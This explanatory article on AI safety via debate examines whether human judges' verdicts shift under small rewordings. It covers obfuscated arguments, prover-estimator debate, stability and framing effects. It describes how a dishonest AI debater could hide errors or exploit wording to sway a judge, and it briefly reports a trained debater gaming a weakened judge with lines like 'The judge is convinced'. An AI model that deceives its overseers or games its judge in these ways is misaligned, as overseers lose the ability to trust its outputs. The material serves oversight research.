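# Sensitivity of Human Verdicts to Small Rewordings and Changes in Arguments

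## What it means for a judge's verdict to be sensitive to wording

A person's verdict on an argument is sensitive to wording if it changes when someone puts the same argument in different words. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied such effects for decades. These effects now also matter to AI safety researchers, because some proposals for supervising advanced AI systems end with a person reading an argument and deciding whether to believe it.

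Those proposals, including debate, address what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of how to reward an AI system for good work when the work is too difficult for a person to check directly.

### Debate as a way of supervising AI

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system towards whatever wins.

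Their example is a debate between two systems, Alice and Bob, about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who had forgotten about the passport and had never heard of the expedited service might favour Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again. The debate stops when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

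The debaters in this game don't list every consideration, but follow a single line of argument down to a point that the judge can settle. This makes the method attractive, since the full tree of points and counterpoints may be far too large for anyone to read. It also makes the verdict depend heavily on a few sentences. For example, removing the word "only" from Bob's last line would not change the fact about the passport office, but a judge might find that fact less reassuring.

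Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds. They also proved that if a simple algorithm judges the debate, perfect play by the debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone, such as finding the best moves in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Such an algorithm always returns the same output for the same input, but a human judge may not. One of the worries they list is that people may believe whatever they want to hear.

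A verdict also affects more than the debate it settles, because the systems train on it. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates. That model would presumably learn any wording effects in the human verdicts. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training, and they name "biased and context-sensitive judgement" as one of five bottlenecks.

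People seem to judge more accurately after reading a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about a scientific or technical subject outside their expertise, read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. There is much less research on the separate question of whether the same people would have reached the same verdicts if the debaters had worded their arguments a little differently.

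### The open research question

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, has asked for experiments on something close to this. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda assumes that oversight procedures depend on stability, which informally means that small changes in the inputs should not produce drastically different outputs. The agenda says that proving stability may be impossible, so it asks for experiments with human subjects on the effects of small perturbations. It lists this among questions on which the institute knows of no prior work. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* agenda makes the same request but does not call for human subjects.

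One recent experiment comes close to measuring this sensitivity. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, a language model had rewritten one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, for instance by adding jargon or logical fallacies, while the other side's speeches stayed the same. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points.

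That is good evidence that presentation can sway the judge of a debate, but weaker evidence about the effect of small changes. The rewrites covered whole speeches, and the longer versions contained an extra supporting reason. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI models towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

### A running example

Suppose that a debater offers the following argument to a judge, who must decide whether a town should install a new water filter.

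> The town should install the new filter. In the trial, the water stayed clean in 90 of 100 homes. Most of the engineers who examined the filter judged it reliable.

The first sentence is the main claim, and the other two are subclaims, smaller claims that support it. Now consider three edits, each made to the original text on its own:

- **Synonym.** "Examined" becomes "inspected".
- **Reversed description.** The second sentence becomes "In the trial, the water did not stay clean in 10 of 100 homes."
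- **Weaker quantity.** "Most of the engineers" becomes "some of the engineers".

Low sensitivity is desirable only for some edits. Hardly anyone would defend a judge who changed sides over the synonym. The reversed description reports the same trial result as a loss instead of a gain, though a reader might wonder why an advocate of the filter would put it that way. The third edit changes the meaning. A judge who reads "some" has less reason to favour the filter than one who reads "most", and a verdict that never responded to such a change would suggest that the judge was not reading the argument.

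### Changing the text and changing the evidence

Debate theorists usually mean a different kind of small change, which need not involve wording. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system whose research paper depends on a statistical assumption. The system defends the assumption by saying that a majority of the published papers in the field support it. If there are 99 papers and the system claims that 66 support the assumption, at least 17 of those must turn out wrong before the majority disappears. If it claims 50, one wrong paper overturns the conclusion. Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, the opposing debater can win by showing that an argument is fragile in this second way.

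The theorists' formal condition of stability concerns changes in the probability that a subclaim is true, and it limits how far errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim. Replacing a word with a synonym changes the text but not the evidence. Changing "most engineers judged it reliable" to "some engineers judged it reliable" changes both. The new subclaim is more likely to be true because it is weaker, but it gives the main claim less support.

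Li and colleagues represent human judgment as a function that takes in a question and returns a yes or a no. Two wordings of one question are different inputs, so the function can return different answers for them. For example, a judge might think it 80% likely that most engineers who "examined" the filter judged it reliable, but only 70% likely when the word is "inspected". The rewording then changes the probability the judge assigns to a subclaim. The theory addresses whether that change alters the verdict, which depends on how much the argument relies on the subclaim.

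### Average shift and flip rate

An experimenter who has edited an argument can count the resulting movement in two ways. The average shift is the change, in percentage points, in the share of judges who give a certain verdict. The flip rate is the share of individual verdicts that differ between the two versions. Take ten judges who read the filter argument in its original form and again with the synonym:

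| Version | Judges 1–3 | Judges 4–6 | Judges 7–9 | Judge 10 | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Examined" | install | install | reject | reject | 6 of 10 |
| "Inspected" | reject | install | install | reject | 6 of 10 |

If 30% of the judges move towards one side and 30% move away from it, the changes cancel and the average shift is zero, but the flip rate is 60%. In general, if these shares are *a* and *b*, the average shift is *a* − *b* and the flip rate is *a* + *b*.

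An average shift therefore sets a minimum for the flip rate but often barely limits the maximum. If an edit raises a side's support from 50% to 58.6%, the flip rate could be anything from 8.6% to 91.4%. Liu and colleagues showed each participant only one version, so their experiment measures the average shift but not how many people would have switched. Carro and colleagues questioned the same people before and after a debate and report that it corrected far more beliefs than it reversed, so their gain of about 16 points is the net result of movement in both directions. However, a whole debate is a much bigger change than an edit.

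The average shift matters more to a debater who wants to win, because it measures how many judges a choice of words gains. The flip rate matters more to someone who has to rely on one judge's verdict in one case. The essay *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models a human's answer as partly random and notes that a procedure can filter out this noise if it samples enough answers. Flips that are equally likely to go either way are noise in this sense, so asking more judges helps with them, but it does not remove an average shift.

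Flip rates are harder to measure in people than in AI judges. A person who reads both versions may remember the first verdict and stick to it, whereas an AI judge can read the second version with no memory of the first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a "position-flip rate" for several AI judges, which is 0.320 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and between 0.117 and 0.147 for models from the company MiniMax. People's verdicts also vary when nothing has changed, which researchers call occasion noise, so part of any human flip rate would appear even without an edit.

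The way verdicts are recorded also affects how many count as changed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges for probabilities, so that a judge who learned little from a debate could say so. If only the favoured side is recorded, a move from 52% to 48% counts as a changed verdict, but a drop from 90% to 60% does not.

### How to read the size of an effect

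Studies of wording report their results in three main units, the simplest of which is the percentage-point shift. In the detective experiment the shift was 8.6 points, so about nine more judges in every 100 sided with the rewritten speeches than would have otherwise. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.9 to 14.2, so the true shift could plausibly be as small as three points or as large as fourteen. Liu and colleagues measured the shift against an unmanipulated baseline, so moving the rewriting from one side of the debate to the other would change a side's support by twice as much, or roughly 17 points.

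When judges answer on a scale, researchers often report the standardised mean difference, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. Suppose judges who read the original filter argument give an average probability of 60% that the town should install the filter, judges who read an edited version give 64%, and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points. Then *d* is 4/20, or 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the second group are above the first group's average, compared with 50% if the edit had no effect.

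A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities move together. Suppose judges also rate how easy the argument was to read, and this rating has a correlation of 0.1 with the probability they give. A judge whose rating is one standard deviation above average will then tend to give a probability a tenth of a standard deviation above average, which is two points if the standard deviation of the probabilities is again 20. Ease of reading would account for 1% of the variance in the probabilities (the square of 0.1), but the correlation alone could not show that ease caused any of it.

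For two groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.1, which helps when comparing studies. None of the three units measures how often verdicts flip.

### Five views and what divides them

Debate theorists, including Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, hold that debaters can be restricted to arguments that tolerate small errors in their subclaims. Psychologists who study framing effects, in which people judge the same facts differently when they are described differently, expect verdicts to depend on the description. The review *Man and machine* (2026) cites experiments that found such effects among jurors and professional judges. Critics reply that a speaker's choice of words carries information, so a judge who responds to it may be reasoning well. Persuasion researchers who have compared many messages tend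 to think that most changes of wording have little effect on people. Those who expect debaters to exploit wording answer that training a system to win will favor the rare changes that have a large effect. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a debater trained with a weakened AI judge and no opponent began writing remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

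Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If the reversed description of the filter trial tells the judge something new, it is not a mere rewording, and the framing psychologists and their critics are describing the same result in two ways. Other parts can be tested by experiment, such as whether judges believe a text more when it is easier to read, and whether close attention or a reply from the other side weakens that effect. Researchers can also measure how often the same judge would give different verdicts on an unchanged text, and whether some judges are more consistent than others. It may be hardest to establish how much a debater could gain by searching through thousands of wordings, because the average effect of ordinary edits does little to predict the effect of the best wording.

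## The view that arguments can be built to tolerate small errors

Debate theorists accept that people make mistakes when they judge arguments. They proposed restricting debaters to arguments that tolerate small errors in response to experiments in which people played the AI systems and found a way to defeat an honest opponent.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

Debaters follow a single line of argument because the whole argument is too long for the judge to read. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can follow may even be too long for the AI system to write out, although the system's own reasoning is short. Following one line works only if the honest debater knows which subclaim to choose at each step.

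In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates about physics questions between human debaters in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they called an obfuscated argument. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these subclaims is false but doesn't know which. Anyone who could always tell could find the factors by repeatedly narrowing the range.

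The honest debater also has an argument, a long proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, without saying which. The two situations look almost the same to the judge, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest one, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues for that subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

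Honest arguments about the same questions were long as well. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two such arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. An error in any one of many claims could undermine the whole argument. To side with the honest debater on the last claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. A rewording that lowered a judge's confidence from 99% to 97% could lead to the wrong verdict in such a debate.

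They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for random checks to find an error, or robust enough that its conclusion would be correct unless it had many errors. One later protocol relied on small arguments and made the debaters write out everything a human judge might need, which gives up the main advantage of debate. Work on robust arguments led to the idea of stability.

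### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, makes the argument. The estimator, Bob, does not have to find the error in it, and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
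3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking account of the answers to the earlier ones.
4. Someone compares these probabilities with Bob's probability for the main claim. If they point to a different figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points. If they point the other way, she loses points. If she said "about right", nothing changes hands.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that as the main claim.
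6. In the last round, a human judge says whether the remaining claim is true, and this answer takes the place of Bob's next set of probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor every round. In the plain-language account in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge also makes the comparison in step 4.

Suppose the town's new filter keeps water clean, but Bob puts the probability of this at 20%. Alice says that is too low and cites results from many separate homes. If Bob admits that most of the results are probably sound, his own figures imply a probability well above 20%, and Alice wins the stake. To keep up the lie, he must also understate the probability that individual results are sound. Alice then moves the debate to the home whose result he has understated most. Eventually a person answers a simple question about a single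 test, so Bob can only delay being proved wrong. Because the stakes have been rising, Alice then gains more than she has lost so far.

### How far errors can spread

If Alice's argument had collapsed whenever a single result was unsound, Bob could have kept up his lie by doubting every result very slightly. Stability limits how small those doubts can be. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defines an argument as ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

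For a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If each subclaim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the main claim has a 50% chance of being wrong if the errors never coincide, 40% if they are independent, and 5% if they always coincide. The definition uses the worst case, 50%.

If a claim needs the support of a majority of published papers and two thirds support it, ρ is 4, so 5% errors can overturn the claim at most 20% of the time. Errors reach that limit if, on one occasion in five, a quarter of the supporting papers are wrong together, which is just enough to remove the majority, and on the other four occasions none are. Each supporting paper is then wrong 5% of the time.

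The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly required Bob's *conditional* probabilities to be close to the truth, meaning the probability of each subclaim given any possible set of answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition uses *marginal* probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is wrong. Limiting the conditional probabilities stops errors from clustering, because even if the first ten papers were all wrong, the eleventh would still have at most a 5% chance of being wrong. A claim supported by 66 papers out of 99 would then lose its majority about twice in 100 million cases, compared with up to one time in five under the corrected definition.

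Bob doesn't have to follow any such restriction. He can say that the papers are probably all fine, but that if one is wrong, many are. The debate uses one random draw of the answers, and on most draws his figures look nearly accurate. Alice can point to his largest error on the answers drawn, but not to errors on sequences of answers that are rarely drawn.

The correction also changed the definition of stability. The 2025 definition required ρ to be less than 1, so that errors shrank between the subclaims and the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave an example in which subclaims believed with 90% probability together justify 95% confidence in the conclusion. Marginal probabilities can't guarantee this for an argument that fails when all its subclaims fail, because the subclaims might all be wrong at once. The corrected definition therefore allows errors to grow, and ρ measures by how much.

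### Why only an honest prover needs stability

Suppose Alice is lying and has hidden one false subclaim among ten, without knowing which one it is. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one she chooses is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, he can be off by one point. She also can't gain by claiming his estimates are too low, because in one case out of ten she has chosen the false subclaim and loses heavily.

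*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that Bob always has a defence of this kind. He can produce probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, and he needs only moderately more computation than she does. The proof does not assume stability, so a dishonest Alice gains almost nothing on average even from a fragile argument.

The result is limited because the proof constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find a good strategy some other way. In the discussion below the post with Brown-Cohen, Irving adds that the two debaters must be the same model or similar ones, because a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

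Now suppose that Alice is honest and all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same ten estimates of 90%. These estimates are consistent with a zero probability for the main claim if he claims that exactly one subclaim is false. Alice knows that he has told a large lie about the main claim, but in the next round she can only point to errors of ten percentage points. The table shows how small the errors can get when Bob denies a true claim outright.

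| | All ten subclaims needed (ρ = 10) | Two-thirds majority (ρ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Least error in some subclaim, round 1 | 10 points | 25 points |
| Round 2 | 1 point | 6.3 points |
| Round 3 | 0.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Scale of Alice's guaranteed reward (three rounds) | 1/10,000 | 1/256 |

The last row follows from the others. The error that Alice can expose may shrink by a factor of ρ each round, so the stakes have to grow by about the same factor for her to gain overall when she finally exposes it. If the largest stake is 1, the reward for a correct answer at the start can be only about 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of rounds. A tiny reward is hard to learn from, because training may need a very large number of debates before the advantage of honesty becomes noticeable.

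A true but fragile claim therefore fares about as badly as a false one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider this acceptable for safety because the protocol gives no answer to an unstable question instead of a wrong one. They add that the protocol would not be very useful if a large fraction of the relevant questions were unstable.

### Letting the opponent reject a fragile argument

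In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks up a claim, but she also states whether each subclaim is true. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with it. A human judge decides whether the subclaim left after the last round is true.

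The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, which comes from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs to determine an answer. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing the answers to all of them would reverse the answer to the main claim. Each sensitive block *B* is assigned a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more. For any one subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it must add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under these limits.

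When a claim needs ten true subclaims, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so all ten can have a weight of 1, for a total of 10. When 66 papers out of 99 support a claim that needs a majority, Alice's opponent has to reverse at least 17 of the 66. Spreading the weight evenly over all sets of 17 gives a total of 66/17, or about 3.9, which approaches 4 for larger collections with the same share of support. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, each of the 50 is a sensitive block and the total is 50. Li and colleagues treat this total as equivalent to the ρ in the stability condition.

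The calculation also lets Bob choose a subclaim without knowing which ones are false, as long as he knows how the argument fits together. In the case of the 66 papers, he picks one at random. If the main claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 answers must be wrong, so he has about a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρ per round and 1/ρ^*d* over *d* rounds.

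With three rounds of majority claims and ρ = 4, Bob would catch a lie in at least 1 in 64 debates on average. He would have a 95% chance of catching it if he repeated the debate about 190 times, which is far fewer than the nearly one million final claims in the full argument with 99 papers at each level. For three rounds in which all ten subclaims must hold, Bob would need about 3,000 repetitions, which is more than the 1,000 final claims in the full argument.

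Li and colleagues also strengthen the guarantee. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's defence works on average over many questions, and he may need a different strategy for each of Alice's. In the new protocol, honest play is the best policy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. That should make training more stable, although nobody has yet shown this with trained models.

They also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. A checker that can learn about human judgment only by asking a person questions must ask a number that grows in proportion to ρ^*d*, even if it sees the entire argument and has an honest Bob to help. With ρ = 10 and three rounds, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 800 questions. The proof assumes that the final questions are all different. Doing better would require some knowledge of how human judgment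 works internally, like reading a function's code instead of only running it.

### Stepwise proofs and independent evidence

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that the stability condition excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that requires all of its steps to be correct. She also argued that the protocol does not solve her original problem of telling honest arguments of this kind apart from dishonest ones. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated prevents dishonest arguments from succeeding, but it also rejects the honest ones.

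Barnes was commenting on the 2025 definition. The corrected one does not exclude such proofs outright, but it is of little use for them. If Alice divides a 1,000-step proof into ten parts, each part into ten sections and each section into ten steps, then ρ is 10. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob then has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a single bad step, the same as if he picked a step at random. Halving the proof ten times gives almost the same chance, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

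One reply is that an honest debater can often find a different argument for the same conclusion. Researchers who combine many studies routinely leave out one study at a time to check whether the result holds, and a programmer can defend a piece of code by showing that it passes many tests. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

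The 2025 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* turned this idea into a theorem. It replaced each question to the human judge with several questions about independent pieces of evidence and took a majority vote on the answers. John von Neumann used this approach in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The vote is repeated at every level with fresh evidence, so if each vote combines five answers, three levels need 125 independent pieces of evidence for every original question. The July 2026 version does not contain this construction.

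Independence is also very difficult to check. The 2025 version acknowledges that the protocol does not check it, and that safety depends on it once voting is used to obtain stability. The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* works out what happens without it. Its author says that no specialist has checked the note, but the main formula is a standard one. Suppose that each of *n* pieces of evidence misleads the judge with probability *p*, and that the errors on any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the share of misleading pieces is then

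*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

If *r* is zero, the variance falls towards zero as the evidence accumulates. Otherwise it never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*r*. The *n* pieces of evidence are equivalent to *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent pieces, which can never exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.01, 100 pieces are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, 1,000 are equivalent to about 91, and no number of pieces is equivalent to more than 100.

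The damage depends on the form of the correlation. If each piece misleads the judge 5% of the time and *r* is 0.01, a majority vote over unlimited evidence could still be wrong in up to about 0.2% of cases. With *r* at 0.1, the figure is about 2%. In the extreme case, one hidden flaw makes all the pieces fail together, and the vote is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single piece. Testing the pieces one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each still has a 5% error rate. The note suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover, which would at least put a limit on the risk.

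For instance, 66 papers might all rely on the same faulty dataset. A judge who can't see the fault will approve whichever paper Bob selects. A turn of phrase could have the same effect if it makes weak papers sound convincing and Alice uses it in all her summaries.

For mathematics, the July 2026 version proposes another reply, which is to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The computer's accuracy does not decline over a long chain of steps, and it gives the same result every time, so the chain no longer has to tolerate errors. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended.

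The remaining case is long arguments in ordinary language. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, suggested testing how often stable arguments exist with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof, but the judge wouldn't. He was unsure what independent evidence would look like in this test, since the debaters would have to argue about which proof is natural.

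### Where wording enters the theory

Stability depends only on how a claim relies on its subclaims, so one can calculate ρ for a majority vote without knowing anything about the people who will judge the subclaims. The main theorems of both protocols treat human judgment as a fixed function, and the proofs assume its answers to the final questions are correct. A low ρ therefore does not imply that a judge will give the same verdict when someone rewords the argument.

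A judge's sensitivity to wording can affect the outcome at two points. The more obvious one is the final question. Bob may steer the debate to a false subclaim, but the judge may accept it because Alice has phrased it well. Rejecting a true claim because of its wording can be just as serious. Suppose judges do this for one in 100 true final claims, independently from debate to debate. Over the 190 repetitions that Bob needs to catch a liar in the example above, an honest Alice would lose at least once about 85% of the time, so a single loss would no longer prove that she had lied.

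The other point is any step where a person decides what the subclaims imply. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's version, the judge must say in every round whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. A judge might think "most engineers judged it reliable" and "a few engineers had doubts" fit quite different probabilities, even if both describe the same survey. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by having everyone agree at the start on a simple rule, such as a majority vote. They still require that people can easily verify that the rule fits the claim, and Alice loses if she proposes a breakdown that the rule rejects. Someone must also decide whether pieces of evidence are independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can do this accurately for even three pieces.

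The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is a *safety case*, a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, in this example doing AI research inside a company. The argument compares debate with an imaginary procedure that would explore every possible argument and put every final question to a simulated human judge. Real training can only approximate this procedure, so the safety case must show that small changes in the probabilities would not alter the procedure's result. This is the stability assumption, and in the version that UK AISI posted online, the space for supporting evidence is blank.

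The accuracy of the human answers is a separate claim in the same safety case. UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out during training but is concerned about systematic ones, which it proposes to measure in trial debates. Rewording could produce either kind. A stable argument should tolerate a rewording that shifts a judge's probability for one subclaim by a few points. But if the same wording makes judges wrongly accept many subclaims, the errors are correlated and a low ρ offers little protection.

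## The view that judgments depend on the description: framing effects

Both debate protocols treat human judgment as a function that takes a worded question and returns an answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who began the study of framing effects, argued that the answer depends on the description as well as the facts. If they are right, a debater can sometimes change a verdict without changing the evidence.

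### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read about the lives each programme would save, and another of 155 read about the deaths. The table gives the options and the share of each group that chose them.

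| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72%) | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two certain options have the same outcome. The two gambles are also identical. Yet support for the certain option was 50 percentage points lower among the students who read about deaths.

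This result conflicts with a principle called *invariance*. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman write that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." Two descriptions represent the same problem if the person choosing would agree, on reflection, that they do. In their earlier paper, they compared the principle to eyesight, since a person's judgment of which of two mountains is taller should not depend on where the person stands. Some theorists had given up other principles of rational choice to fit experimental results. Tversky and Kahneman thought invariance could not be given up in this way, because it seems essential to any account of how people ought to choose.

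One of their later examples is closer to what a debate judge reads, because it presents statistics as evidence. Researchers gave people figures on two treatments for lung cancer. One group read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and that all 100 live through radiation therapy. Another read that 10 die during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Both groups also saw figures for one year and five years, framed the same way. Radiation was chosen by 18% of the 217 people who read about survival and 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

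Dividing a problem into parts can also change what people choose. In the 1981 paper, 150 students made two choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most students (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and only 3% did the opposite. When the two choices are combined, the popular pair gives a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better in both cases. All 86 students who saw the totals chose the better pair. A debate judge also sees one part of a larger question at a time, but has to decide what is true rather than which gamble is preferable.

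### Why the two wordings pull apart

Tversky and Kahneman explained these results with *prospect theory*, in which people value an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, which the wording helps set. When the disease problem mentions lives saved, the reference point is that all 600 people die, so saving 200 is a gain. When it mentions deaths, the reference point is that nobody dies, so 400 deaths are a loss.

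The second part of the explanation is the *value function*, *v*, which converts gains and losses into how good or bad they seem. It is S-shaped because each further gain adds less value than the one before, and each further loss hurts less than the one before. For example, the difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 seems larger than the difference between $110 and $120. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, applies this to the disease problem:

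- **Lives saved:** *v*(200) > ⅓ × *v*(600), so the certain option seems better.
- **Deaths:** *v*(−400) < ⅔ × *v*(−600), so the certain option seems worse.

For example, suppose that the value of a gain is the square root of the number of lives saved, and the value of a loss is minus the square root of the number lost. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, which is better than a one-third chance of saving 600, worth 8.2. Losing 400 for certain is worth −20, which is worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, worth −16.3. Any curve with the same S-shape gives the same two preferences. If the value function were a straight line, the wording would make no difference, because the certain option and the gamble would tie under both wordings.

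Prospect theory also holds that losses have a stronger effect than gains of the same size, but this isn't needed to explain the framing effect here, because it would make both losses worse by the same factor. The theory's account of probability does contribute. People tend to give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which makes the gamble less attractive when it offers a gain and less frightening when it threatens a loss.

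Even with a curved value function, people could satisfy invariance by translating every description into one standard form before evaluating it. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people do something like this with language. Listeners soon forget whether a sentence was active or passive and remember only its content. However, people don't seem to translate losses into gains in the same way.

Prospect theory can therefore explain sensitivity to wording only when the rewording moves a reference point. Changing "examined" to "inspected" in the filter argument does not move one, so the theory gives no reason to expect a different verdict.

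### Risky choices, attributes and goals

The disease problem is an example of *risky-choice framing*, one of three types of framing that Levin, Schneider and Gaeth distinguished in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998). In this type, people choose between options that differ in risk, and the wording presents the outcomes as gains or as losses.

*Attribute framing* varies the description of a single feature of one thing. A shop can describe the same ground beef as 80% lean or 20% fat, and people tend to rate things more highly when the description is positive. Most researchers think this happens because a positive word brings other positive things to mind. The curve of the value function does not explain the effect, because this example involves no gamble.

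*Goal framing* concerns the consequences of doing something or failing to do it. Dorison, Coles and colleagues (2022), in *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety*, cite the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which told the public to wear a mask and save lives. It could instead have warned that lives might be lost if people did not wear masks.

The reversed description of the filter trial, in which the water "did not stay clean in 10 of 100 homes", is attribute framing. A debater who warned that families would go on drinking dirty water unless the town installed the filter would be using goal framing. Debate judges may encounter risky-choice framing, the most famous kind, least often. It fits a debate less easily because the judge usually has to decide whether a claim is true, not whether to take a gamble.

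Speakers can also frame an issue by choosing which facts to stress, for example by describing government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as an expense. Researchers have not considered it irrational to respond to this *emphasis framing*, because the two descriptions are not equivalent. Kühberger cites a count of 380 papers on framing, of which about 60% used emphasis framing and about 20% used equivalent descriptions. A result about "framing" from communication research is therefore often about a change of content.

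### How well the effects replicate

The disease problem has replicated well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave it to 6,271 people in the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. Of the 36 samples, 25 were from the United States and 11 from other countries, and all the research teams followed the same procedure. The effect had the same direction as in 1981 but was about half as large, with a *d* of 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67) compared with 1.13.

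The result was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, which is about what we would expect when many of them had only around 100 people. The size of the effect varied no more between samples than it would by chance. It was about the same in the United States and abroad, and in laboratories and online.

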